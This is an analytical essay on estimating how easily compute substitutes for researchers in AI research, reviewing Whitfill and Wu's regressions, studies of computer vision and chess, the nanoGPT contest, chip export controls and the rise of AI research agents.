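Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to AI researchers. The more easily a lab could replace researchers with compute, the more it would have increased its compute per researcher in response. Whitfill and Wu used this idea to make the first estimates of σ for frontier AI research. When they measured compute in arithmetic operations, their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments on near-frontier models, their estimate was −0.10, which is close to fixed proportions.

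### From prices to σ

Let w be the price of a unit of labour and r the price of a unit of experiment compute. When a lab buys its research effort as cheaply as possible, the ratio of these prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each input contributes. For the CES function, that gives

r/w = (γ/(1−γ)) · (K/L)^(−1/σ)

Taking logarithms and solving for compute per worker gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

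The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope when log compute per worker is plotted against log relative wages. If relative wages rise by 10%, a lab with a σ of 2.58 uses about 28% more compute per worker, and a lab with a σ of 0.5 uses about 5% more.

This equation contains neither algorithmic efficiency nor research effort, so the method doesn't require measuring A. Errors that never change also don't affect the slope. If chips always cost a lab 50% more than their listed price, the error only changes the constant, but it would distort an estimate of ε_K from spending shares. The method still assumes that labs minimize their costs and that the weight γ stays the same while prices change.

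### The data

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024, DeepMind for 2014–2024 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek for 2023–2024. These years add up to 25 observations, although their tables report 27. They built each variable as follows, with all prices in 2023 dollars:

| Variable | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, L | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
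| Training compute, T | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by lab and year | A lab with no major release used as much as the year before |
| Experiment compute, K | One third of T | OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024 holds for every lab and year |
| Wage, w | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports | Salary is always 40% of total pay |
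| Compute price, r | Rental price per arithmetic operation of the chips each lab probably used | Rental prices reflect the cost of owning chips |

They also assume that AI systems did none of the research labour before 2025. They consider this assumption safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

Some of the figures are far off in absolute terms. A reader of the online version calculated that the method gives OpenAI about $30 million of research compute, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. One of the authors replied that this doesn't bias the slope if the error is unrelated to relative wages. That is correct, but relative wages rose fairly steadily, so any error that also grows or shrinks steadily is related to them. If log relative wages grow by 0.4 a year and the data understate the growth in log compute by 0.1 a year, the estimate of σ is too low by 0.25.

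### Counting experiments instead of operations

If useful experiments have to be near the size of the largest current models, each one costs more as the models grow, even while arithmetic gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

E = x · K/T

If x is 1, a lab whose experiment compute equals its training compute can run one full-size experiment. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of that size, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't change E, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

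One experiment now costs rT/x. Putting that price in place of r, and E in place of K, gives

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(wx/(rT)) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

Replacing E with x · K/T and collecting terms gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimated:

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The only difference from the compute version is the training compute term. The constant includes x, so the value of x doesn't matter as long as researchers haven't got better at extrapolating.

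Whitfill and Wu gave each lab its own constant, so that only changes within a lab affect the slope. They then repeated both regressions on parts of the data and with other ways of measuring prices. Standard errors are in parentheses:

| Data or method | Observations | σ, compute version | σ, experiments version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
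| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A σ below zero is impossible in the model, because it would mean a cost-minimizing lab uses more of an input when its relative price goes up. The main estimate of −0.10 is well within the margin of error of zero.

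These standard errors make the results look more precise than they are. To account for guesswork in their data, Whitfill and Wu also ran simulations that added random noise to each variable, which raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. The data still cover only four labs, and with so few, a common correction makes a 95% confidence interval extend 3.2 standard errors to each side instead of about 2. The interval then runs from 0.5 to 4.7 for the compute version and from −1.4 to 1.2 for the experiments version. Both intervals contain 1, the dividing line between complements and substitutes. The simulated noise was also independent across variables, so it doesn't cover errors that drift in the same direction for years.

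### Why the answer reverses

Three invented growth rates reproduce the conflict. Suppose a lab's training compute grows at 1.5 a year in log terms, its staff at 0.5, and wages relative to the price of compute at 0.4. Experiment compute is a fixed share of training compute, so it also grows at 1.5, and experiment compute per worker grows at 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Dividing 1.0 by 0.4 gives a σ of 2.5, close to the estimate from the compute version.

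We now count experiments. Because K/T is constant, the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same while the staff grows, so experiments per worker fall at 0.5 a year. The price of an experiment rises at 1.1 a year relative to wages, because the models grow at 1.5 and arithmetic gets cheaper at only 0.4. Dividing 0.5 by 1.1 gives a σ of 0.45.

In both calculations the lab's compute bill outgrows its wage bill by 0.6 a year. Whether this makes compute a substitute for researchers or a complement depends on what a unit of compute means. If it means an arithmetic operation, compute got cheaper and still took a growing share of spending, so the lab must have been switching to it, which makes it a substitute. If it means a near-frontier experiment, compute got more expensive as its share grew, so the lab must have found it hard to replace, which makes it a complement.

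If experiment compute is a fixed share of training compute, the two results are the same finding. Steady growth gives a σ above 1 in the compute version whenever compute per worker grows faster than relative wages. If staff numbers are also growing and the coefficient on training compute is held at 1 − σ, as the theory requires, the same growth gives a σ between 0 and 1 in the experiments version.

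This is the problem of biased technical change in a new form. The growth of compute per worker equals σ times the growth of relative wages, plus (1 − σ) · b, where b is the growth in labour's productivity minus the growth in compute's. The compute version sets b to zero. The experiments version sets it to the growth rate of training compute, since a given amount of compute buys a smaller fraction of a frontier run each year. Other values are just as easy to defend, and the same three growth rates then give very different answers:

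| Assumption about experiment compute | b | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make each operation go further, by 1.0 a year | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| An operation is as useful as ever | 0 | 2.5 |
| Useful experiments grow two thirds as fast as training runs | 1.0 | 0 |
| Useful experiments grow as fast as training runs | 1.5 | 0.45 |

If useful experiments grow half as fast as training runs, which is plausible, the estimate of σ is −0.71. A cost-minimizing lab could not have produced these growth rates under that assumption.

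Nobody knows which row is nearest the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, say it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for the experiments version. If the compute version were correct, they say, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the coefficient on relative wages, but it changed it a great deal. However, apart from the factor of one third, training compute is also the numerator of the variable they are trying to explain, so adding it would change the coefficient even if the compute version were right. Suppose the true σ is 2.5, headcount is unrelated to relative wages, and the random part of labs' compute choices varies as much as headcount does. The coefficient on relative wages would then drop from 2.5 to 1.25 when training compute was added.

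### Experiment compute as a fixed third

The factor of one third comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu call this their coarsest variable. The ratio was probably wrong even for OpenAI, since Josh You's estimate implies that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, the error does not affect the substitution estimate in the compute version, because the constant term absorbs a constant error of any size.

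In the experiments version, a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never varies, for any lab, in eleven years. Replacing K with T/3 turns the equation into one for staff:

ln L = constant − σ · ln(w/r) + σ · ln T

Experiment compute no longer appears in the equation, which is now a regression of headcount on relative wages and training compute. The estimate of σ depends on whether labs employed fewer people when relative wages were higher.

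A lab might respond to a rise in relative wages by running twice as many experiments with the same staff. This would substitute compute for labour, but the data would show no change in experiments or staff. If all labs did this, the estimate would be zero however large the true σ was. The regression can detect only substitution through hiring, and labs growing as fast as they can may not pay much attention to chip prices when they hire. Whitfill and Wu concede in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" because it treats one of the inputs as constant.

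The experiments version explains 98% of the variation in compute per worker, compared with 86% for the compute version. The better fit isn't evidence for the experiments version, because that version uses training compute to explain a ratio with training compute in its numerator.

There is a test that the published tables leave out. In theory, the coefficient on ln T is 1 − σ, so an estimate of −0.10 for σ should come with a coefficient of 1.10. Whitfill and Wu let the regression choose this coefficient freely and don't report it. It is very unlikely to be 1.10. With σ at −0.10, the equation for staff becomes

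ln L = constant + 0.10 · ln(w/r) − 0.10 · ln T

Training compute grew much faster than relative wages, so this equation implies that the labs' staff shrank over the period, when it actually grew a great deal. Constraining the coefficient to match the theory would therefore give a different σ. In the example with three growth rates, σ becomes 0.45, which still makes experiments and labour complements but is far from fixed proportions. With a σ of 0.45 and an ε_K of 0.5, unlimited labour could raise research effort at most about 1.8-fold without more compute, whereas with a σ of zero, extra labour would add nothing.

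### The two checks that weaken the compute version

Whitfill and Wu overstate the robustness of the compute version when they describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results. Using only the years from 2020 cuts σ to 1.49, less than one standard error above 1. Much of the evidence for easy substitution therefore comes from the early years, when DeepMind and OpenAI were the only labs in the data and neither was yet training anything like a modern language model.

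The estimate of 0.89 comes from treating algorithmic progress as a further fall in the price of compute. If efficiency doubles every eight months, an operation does more useful research each year, and the price that matters to the lab is r/A. But the amount of useful compute is then AK instead of K, so the equation should be

ln(AK/L) = σ · ln(wA/r) + constant

One author's online explanation of the calculation included A in the price but not in the quantity. This omission understates the growth in useful compute per worker, and so makes σ too low. If every series followed a straight trend, estimates of 2.58 with no adjustment and 0.89 with only the price adjusted would imply about 1.5 with both adjusted. More generally, the full adjustment adds the same amount to the growth of compute per worker and to the growth of relative wages, which brings their ratio closer to 1 but can't push it below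 1. The corrected figure is close to the estimate for the years since 2020. Both checks suggest that 2.58 is too high, but they don't show that compute and labour are complements.

### Trends and the wage instrument

Compute per worker rose over the period, and so did wages relative to the price of compute. Any two series that rise for a decade will fit a line well, even if neither affects the other. A common safeguard is to give each year its own constant in the regression, which removes changes common to all labs in that year. The slope would then depend on whether labs that faced higher relative wages than their rivals in a given year also used more compute per worker. Whitfill and Wu don't report such a regression. Labs rent similar chips at similar prices, so the estimate would rely mostly on differences in pay, and the pay figures are among the roughest in the data.

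Headcount errors cause a further problem. For DeepMind, and for OpenAI's early years, Whitfill and Wu calculated the average wage by dividing total spending on staff by headcount, which is also the denominator of compute per worker. If they overcounted staff by 10% in some year, the average wage and compute per worker would both be too low by the same percentage. Such errors lie along a slope of exactly 1 and pull both estimates towards it, so better headcounts might well have moved the two estimates even further apart.

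The same forces that raise compute per worker may also raise relative wages. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a general improvement in researchers' productivity, which makes researchers more expensive and lets each of them use more chips. This would show up in the regression as substitution. To guard against this, they used the local wage for skilled workers, adjusted for exchange rates, as an instrument. Local wages affect what a lab has to pay, but Whitfill and Wu argue that these wages are unlikely to affect how a global AI company does research in the short run.

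The results barely changed, at 2.77 for the compute version and 0.13 for the experiments version. An instrument is useful only if it predicts the variable it replaces, which researchers usually measure with the first-stage F-statistic. A common rule of thumb treats values below 10 as weak. The F-statistic was 125 in the compute version but only 9.9 in the experiments version, where the regression also includes training compute. Most of the instrument's apparent strength therefore came from movements it shared with training compute, probably their common upward trend.

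Local wages trend upward too, so using them as an instrument doesn't solve the problem of trends. Because each lab has its own constant, the estimate relies on changes over time in each place, not on permanent differences between, say, London and Hangzhou. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so their local wages are nearly the same. Skilled wages there rise during technology booms, which also give AI labs more money for chips. The instrument doesn't address chip prices either, and these account for most of the change in relative prices. Whitfill and Wu write that they are still looking for better instruments.

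### How economists handle capital and labour

Economists have used similar equations for decades to estimate the substitution between capital and labour, and their results also depend on assumptions about technical change. Oberfield and Raval, who study American manufacturing, review these estimates. In 1976, Ernst Berndt assumed that technical change was neutral and found an elasticity of about 1 in American data. Later studies of similar data allowed for biased technical change and found 0.5 to 0.9. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared changes in the price of capital across countries and found 1.25. These estimates span a narrower range than Whitfill and Wu's two, but they also fall on both sides of 1.

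Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested estimation methods on artificial data with a known elasticity in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*. The most accurate estimates came from estimating the production function together with the conditions for minimizing costs, rather than from a single equation. Measuring every variable relative to a common starting point, which economists call normalization, improved the results further. Whitfill and Wu used a single equation. To estimate the production function as well, they would need a yearly measure of each lab's algorithmic progress, and would face the measurement problems their method was designed to avoid.

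Estimates also depend on method across the wider literature. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average elasticity of 0.9. They attributed much of this to journals' preference for certain results, to comparisons between countries, and to studies that left out the condition for the cost-minimizing amount of capital. They estimated that the average would be 0.3 without these influences. A single dataset with 27 observations is therefore weak evidence, since even thousands of estimates on well-measured inputs could be off by that much on average.

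Oberfield and Raval instead used data on individual factories in places with different wages, and estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. With data on thousands of factories, an economist can compare plants that face different prices in the same year, which holds technology roughly constant. They also accounted for an industry being able to substitute more easily than any of its plants, because customers can switch from labour-intensive to capital-intensive products. Similarly, an AI lab might be able to substitute between compute and labour even if each of its projects needs them in fixed proportions, because managers can shift resources from projects that need large training runs to projects that mostly need thought.

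### Since 2025

No new estimate of σ from AI labs' prices and inputs seems to have appeared in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list substitutability as still to be measured and call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments are a strong complement to labour, but leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to future work.

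Whitfill hasn't relied on either estimate in later work. A few months after the paper, Whitfill and colleagues forecast AI time horizons using a Cobb–Douglas formula for research effort, which assumes σ = 1. They calculated that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% if labour kept growing, compared with 50% in the model without labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Whitfill wrote with Ho, also uses σ = 1 as a baseline and argues that researchers have already learned most of what they can from the existing data.

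Newer data would at least have one useful difference: labour in the form of AI agents gets cheaper relative to experiments as algorithms improve, which reverses the trend of 2014–2024. When labs buy this kind of labour, its price is the price of the compute that runs the agents. If an agent equivalent to one researcher needs c/A units of compute at a price of r per unit, its wage is r · c/A. The price of chips therefore cancels out of the wage relative to the price of compute, leaving c/A, which falls as algorithms improve.

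The two estimates lead to opposite predictions about how the ratio of a lab's spending on experiments to its spending on agents would change if A tripled. With a σ of 2.5, the ratio should fall about fivefold, as the lab moves its money to the input that has become cheaper. With a σ of 0.45, it should rise about 1.8-fold, because a lab with plenty of cheap labour would need to buy more experiments to keep that labour useful. OpenAI's shift of research compute to coding agents looks more like the first prediction, but the agents also became much more useful over the same months, which could explain the shift whatever the value of σ.

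## Comparing projects and labs whose inputs differ

Comparing the results of projects that had different amounts of compute and numbers of researchers can show what each input contributed, whereas labs' spending reflects what their managers expected each to contribute. Comparing projects from the same year is especially useful because the field's overall progress over time can't explain the differences in their results.

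In a regression, this means giving each year its own constant:

ln(improvement) = constant for the year + λε_K · ln(compute) + λ(1 − ε_K) · ln(labour) + error

The drawback is that the constant also absorbs the level of A and how hard it has become to find new ideas, so the regression can no longer estimate β or r, though it can still show how the gains split between compute and labour.

### Computer vision, 2012–2021

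Besiroglu and colleagues ran this kind of regression on 136 published results in computer vision, 96 on image classification and 40 on object detection. They measured improvement as the increase in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer over the usual baseline model. If the baseline was right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and a new model was right 80% (4 to 1), the improvement was ln(4/3), or 0.29. They measured compute by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the final model.

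Labour was harder to measure, since a list of authors doesn't show how good they are. Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that published it. The network compressed the authors' track records and institutions into a single number, which the study used as the team's "human capital". On papers the network hadn't seen, this number predicted more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, four to five times as much as common measures such as past citations.

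They ran two versions of each regression, one with a time trend:

| Data | Compute elasticity | Human capital elasticity | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.111–0.140 | 0.246–0.350 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 0.246–0.253 | 0.319–0.352 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 0.145–0.176 | 0.278–0.298 | 34–37% |

In the combined data, doubling compute was associated with an 11–13% larger improvement, and doubling human capital with a 21–23% larger one. The implied compute share of 36% is about half the two-thirds share that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget. Using the 36% share with their growth rates would raise the estimated return to labour alone from 0.32 to about 0.70.

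It would be a mistake to use the 36% this way, though, because the study counts only the compute used in each model's final training run. A bigger run makes a model more accurate even without new ideas, so the compute elasticity partly measures the effect of scale. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that omitting the earlier experiments wouldn't bias the elasticity if their compute were a constant multiple of the final run's. But even then, the elasticity would combine what the team learned from the experiments with the gains from scale alone.

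The same problem affects their estimates of σ, which cluster tightly around 1. Compute varied by more than four orders of magnitude across these models, giving the test much more variation to use than a lab's yearly history would. However, errors tend to fall as a power of training compute, and the Cobb–Douglas form assumes a power law. If compute had helped only by making models bigger, the regression would still have found a σ near 1, however badly experiments and researchers substitute for each other. The approximation they used also biases low estimates slightly towards 1. If the projects were spread evenly over a 10,000-fold range of compute per unit of labour, a true σ of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.6.

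Human capital has no natural unit either, as Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge. If a team that is twice as productive has a human capital score only 1.4 times as high, the elasticity for true labour is half the published one, and the compute share in the combined data rises from 34% to 51%. The score is also the same whether a team worked for two months or two years.

Year constants also don't correct for better teams getting more compute. The human capital score misses some of what makes a team good, and if funders can see those qualities and give such teams more compute, the regression will attribute some of the effect of talent to compute. A team with promising early results may also get a larger budget for its final run. Both effects make compute look more important than it was, while errors in the compute figures make it look less important. The published results don't settle whether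 compute's importance is overstated or understated overall.

### Computer chess

Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose development is unusually well documented. A network of computers called Fishtest tests whether each proposed change makes the program stronger before it is adopted. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of Fishtest tests completed each day. To measure A, they converted gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the speedup that would have had the same effect. They counted a gain of about 99 points of Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, as a doubling of speed.

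They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. They could reject the hypothesis that testing made no difference to progress (p = 0.004), but not the equivalent hypothesis for the whole American economy, where productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. At that correlation, 67 years of data are about as informative about λ and β separately as three years would be if the two series were uncorrelated. The volume of chess testing was much less correlated with the program's progress.

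Dividing growth rates, as Ho and Whitfill did for language models, would have given an r of 2.4 for Stockfish, because its efficiency, A, grew 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23%. That is almost three times the better estimate of 0.83. Dividing growth rates works only once A is growing steadily. With an r of 0.83, 23% annual growth in testing can sustain only about 19% annual growth in A, so Stockfish was still improving much faster than its inputs could support in the long run. AI labs scaled up only recently and may be in the same position. If so, the values of r near 1 in earlier sections are too high.

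The chess estimate doesn't separate compute from labour, because each test takes both computing time and a person to write the change. The 0.83 is the joint return if the number of programmers rose in step with testing, but the return to compute alone if that number stayed constant. In the second case, an ε_K of 0.5 would make the joint return twice as high. Contributors may also have run more tests when the program had more room to improve. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable to correct for this but didn't find one.

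### The NanoGPT contest

The nanoGPT contest, which produced the Muon optimizer, comes closer to varying labour alone. Its rules fix the hardware at eight H100 chips and set a target loss, so contestants can win only by finding better methods. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 people had submitted by March 2026 and which together cut training time 31-fold. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries gave a 6.7-fold speedup, adaptations of existing work 3.0-fold, and the contestants' own inventions 1.6-fold.

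In July, METR (2026) estimated how much work went into the records. It interviewed two of the most prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each submission. Since January 2025, each 1% cut in training time had taken about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500 at $150 an hour. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

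These contestants together held 25 records, and they estimated that six of them had taken about 24 hours each. If the six were typical, the labour behind all 25 was worth about $90,000, and compute made up 7% of the total cost. If the contestants also kept costs to a minimum, ε_K in this contest was about 0.07, a tenth of Ho and Whitfill's value for frontier labs.

The hours of work needed for a 1% improvement hardly changed while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR put β near 0 over that range. A β of 0 would easily satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, λ(1 − ε_K) > β. But if λ is 1, a β of 0.5 would raise the hours needed for a 1% gain by only 41% as A doubled, and METR's estimates of hours are probably too rough to detect that. The AI judge's estimates agreed only weakly with the contestants' own, and METR multiplied them by 1.58 (confidence interval 1.07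 to 2.62) to match. METR also doubts that the hours needed would stay constant over a wider range.

Over the contest's full history, the cost of each 1% gain rose from around $200 to $2,500. Much of that increase arises because the early records mostly used techniques that other people had already spent years developing, and the count leaves out that work. METR found that an original idea took about eight times as much effort per 1% as a copied one.

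The contest also shows that algorithms keep improving when training runs don't grow, though more slowly than some estimates imply. METR cites two analyses, by Whitfill and by Gundlach in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which both find that the arithmetic needed to match GPT-2 has fallen about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues use a 700-fold gain since 2019, but that is a reduction in training time on fixed hardware, so it includes software that gets more arithmetic per second out of the same chips. The definition of A counts only arithmetic, and by that measure progress at this scale is less than half as fast in log terms as the threefold yearly gain that researchers have estimated for the frontier.

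METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and the use of 32 H100s to improve on a record from March 2026. When METR rechecked the results, Claude Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, while two older models had found no real improvement. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. This was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and with larger budgets people would have made more progress. Specialized AI systems have also contributed to official records, with gains of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6% according to *Aster* (2026), but METR notes that a person is also credited on each of these records.

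Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs and 7% of the contestants' costs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to a few settings. People and agents used very different mixes of compute and thought on the same problem, which suggests that one can replace the other to some extent. This is weak evidence, because the agents had continuous access to their chips and probably used them wastefully. METR expects that a better setup would lower the cost without much improving the agents' best result.

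I doubt the 7% carries over to frontier labs. Contestants train a model of 124 million parameters in under two minutes, so the contest rewards ideas that take little compute to test. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. METR says developers may need millions of dollars of training compute to tell whether a new pretraining method works on a frontier model. Muon carried over to much larger models, but many of the contest's smaller tricks probably won't.

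### Chip export controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). These rules might help separate the effects of compute and researchers, since they limited Chinese labs' compute but not their staff. One could compare the change in Chinese labs' algorithmic progress after the rules with the change at American labs over the same years.

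Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model took a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a lab with equally good methods and a tenth of the training compute should be about 11 months behind. But by Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023. Chinese labs therefore seem to have had methods at least as good as their rivals' despite running far fewer experiments, which at first glance suggests that compute matters little to algorithmic progress.

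That conclusion would leave out how much Chinese labs learn from American ones. The most important channel is probably distillation, or training on the output of a rival's models. Epoch AI thinks distillation could reduce the compute needed for a given capability several-fold. It notes that developers can distill R1's abilities into a smaller model with about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed the need for experiments.

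The effect researchers would be trying to measure is small by comparison. Suppose the controls halved a lab's experiment compute and left its staff unchanged, with λ at 0.5 and efficiency otherwise growing threefold a year. After a year, the lab's A would be about 20% lower than without the controls if ε_K is 0.67, and 11% lower if ε_K is 0.33. A threefold saving from distillation would equal a full year of algorithmic progress, so researchers would have to subtract it almost exactly to tell the two values of ε_K apart.

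It's also unclear how much the controls reduced Chinese labs' compute. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek used H800s, which NVIDIA designed to comply with the American rules. Chinese firms also stockpiled chips and used restricted ones through cloud services, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese AI companies still had access to restricted chips, and described Tencent's past research on NVIDIA's A100. Public data can't resolve this, because the database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10–20% of China's AI computing performance.

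The export controls may also have changed what researchers looked for. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to innovate in ways that American engineers didn't. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) replies that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development, and that American labs make them too. If Brookings is right, comparing labs before and after the controls would understate the value of chips. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that a lab with restricted hardware can keep finding advances that work at any scale, but will have trouble finding those that pay off only in large training runs. Epoch AI observes that Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from labs with plenty of compute. But those labs also pay more and probably have the best researchers, so this doesn't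 isolate the effect of compute either.

The effect of the US chip export controls is even harder to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first ones, and labs in both countries then started spending much more on language models. No one seems to have published a quantitative estimate of how the controls affected Chinese labs' algorithmic progress, or used them to estimate ε_K or σ. The controls may become more informative if the gap in computing power widens. Huawei's AI data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

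### The surge of AI labour

The arrival of AI agents is the largest recent change in either input. If an agent does as much work in a day as a person, then by mid-August 2026 agents had raised research labour at OpenAI to about 4.1 times what its people alone supplied. Because this changed the mix of inputs so much, one might expect it to reveal σ.

The table gives the expected effect for a lab whose labour rises 4.1-fold with no change in experiment compute. The assumptions are that ε_K was 0.67 at the start, λ is 0.5, and A had been growing threefold a year.

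| σ | Research effort | New yearly growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times as high | 3.6-fold |
| 1 | 1.59 times as high | 4.0-fold |
| 2.5 | 1.84 times as high | 4.4-fold |

Epoch AI estimates that A grows between 2-fold and 50-fold a year, a range too wide for anyone outside the labs to distinguish these rows. The effect on finished models' capabilities would be even smaller, because capabilities also depend on training compute. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the change in the middle row makes capabilities improve only about 11% faster.

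In October 2026, Google DeepMind said that it had seen no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

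Other reports describe larger increases. METR lists a self-reported productivity gain of about fourfold in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, and about twofold in METR's own survey. Anthropic and METR both advise a great deal of caution about these figures. Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in the lines of code that its staff merged. Tadepalli notes that each developer publishes different statistics and that it's unclear whether any of them matter for forecasting.

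These reports may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's figures describe labour rather than the resulting capability, which Google DeepMind's index tracks, and a real fourfold rise in labour could leave such an index almost as steady as before. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also compatible with the October report. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research effort to keep its pace, and AI could have supplied much of that extra effort without speeding up progress. Alternatively, he may have been describing newer models than the report did.

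Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reported gains to estimate how much AI raises research productivity. They calculate that since coding agents appeared, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has raised productivity by about 9%, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15% per point. They stress that the 9% figure is rough and has been increasing. Because the estimate is based on engineers' reports about their own work, it can't be used to check those reports independently.

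Even a clear acceleration would be hard to attribute to agents, because compute was growing too. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Most of those chips may never be used for experiments, and outsiders can't see how many are. But with an ε_K of 0.67, doubling a lab's experiment compute raises research effort by 59%, the same as the 4.1-fold rise in labour does when σ is 1. Outsiders couldn't tell from a lab's results whether it had more compute, more labour, or some of both.

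## Asking researchers and running randomised experiments

Managers at AI labs probably have some idea of what their teams could do with more researchers or more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress their teams would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both. They see this survey as a cheaper substitute for an experiment that gives teams random amounts of each input.

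### What the three answers would reveal

G_L, G_K and G_KL denote the three answers, each as a multiple of the current speed of progress. Together they are enough to solve for λ, ε_K and σ.

Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so G_KL = 2^λ, which gives λ. The split between compute and labour is roughly

ε_K ≈ ln G_K / (ln G_K + ln G_L)

and this is exact when σ is 1. To find σ, multiply the two separate gains and compare the product with the joint gain. If compute and researchers are complements, extra chips are worth more to a lab that also has extra people to use them, so the joint gain is larger than the product. If they are substitutes, each partly makes the other unnecessary, and the joint gain is smaller. With s = (σ − 1)/σ and x = 2^s, the CES function gives

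G_L · G_K = [x + ε_K(1 − ε_K)(x − 1)²]^(λ/s)

G_KL = x^(λ/s)

The only difference is the term with the square, which is positive unless σ is 1. When σ is above 1, the exponent λ/s is positive and this term makes the product larger than the joint gain. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the same term makes the product smaller.

Here are the answers that perfectly informed managers would give if λ is 0.5 and ε_K is two thirds:

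| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Product of the two | Twice both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.41 |

The rows are so close together that a manager would have to know whether doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 10% or by 14%, and I doubt anyone does. Asking about tenfold increases would separate the cases much better, since the product would be 1.9, 3.2 or 4.2, against a joint gain of 3.2. But managers have no experience of tenfold increases in one input alone.

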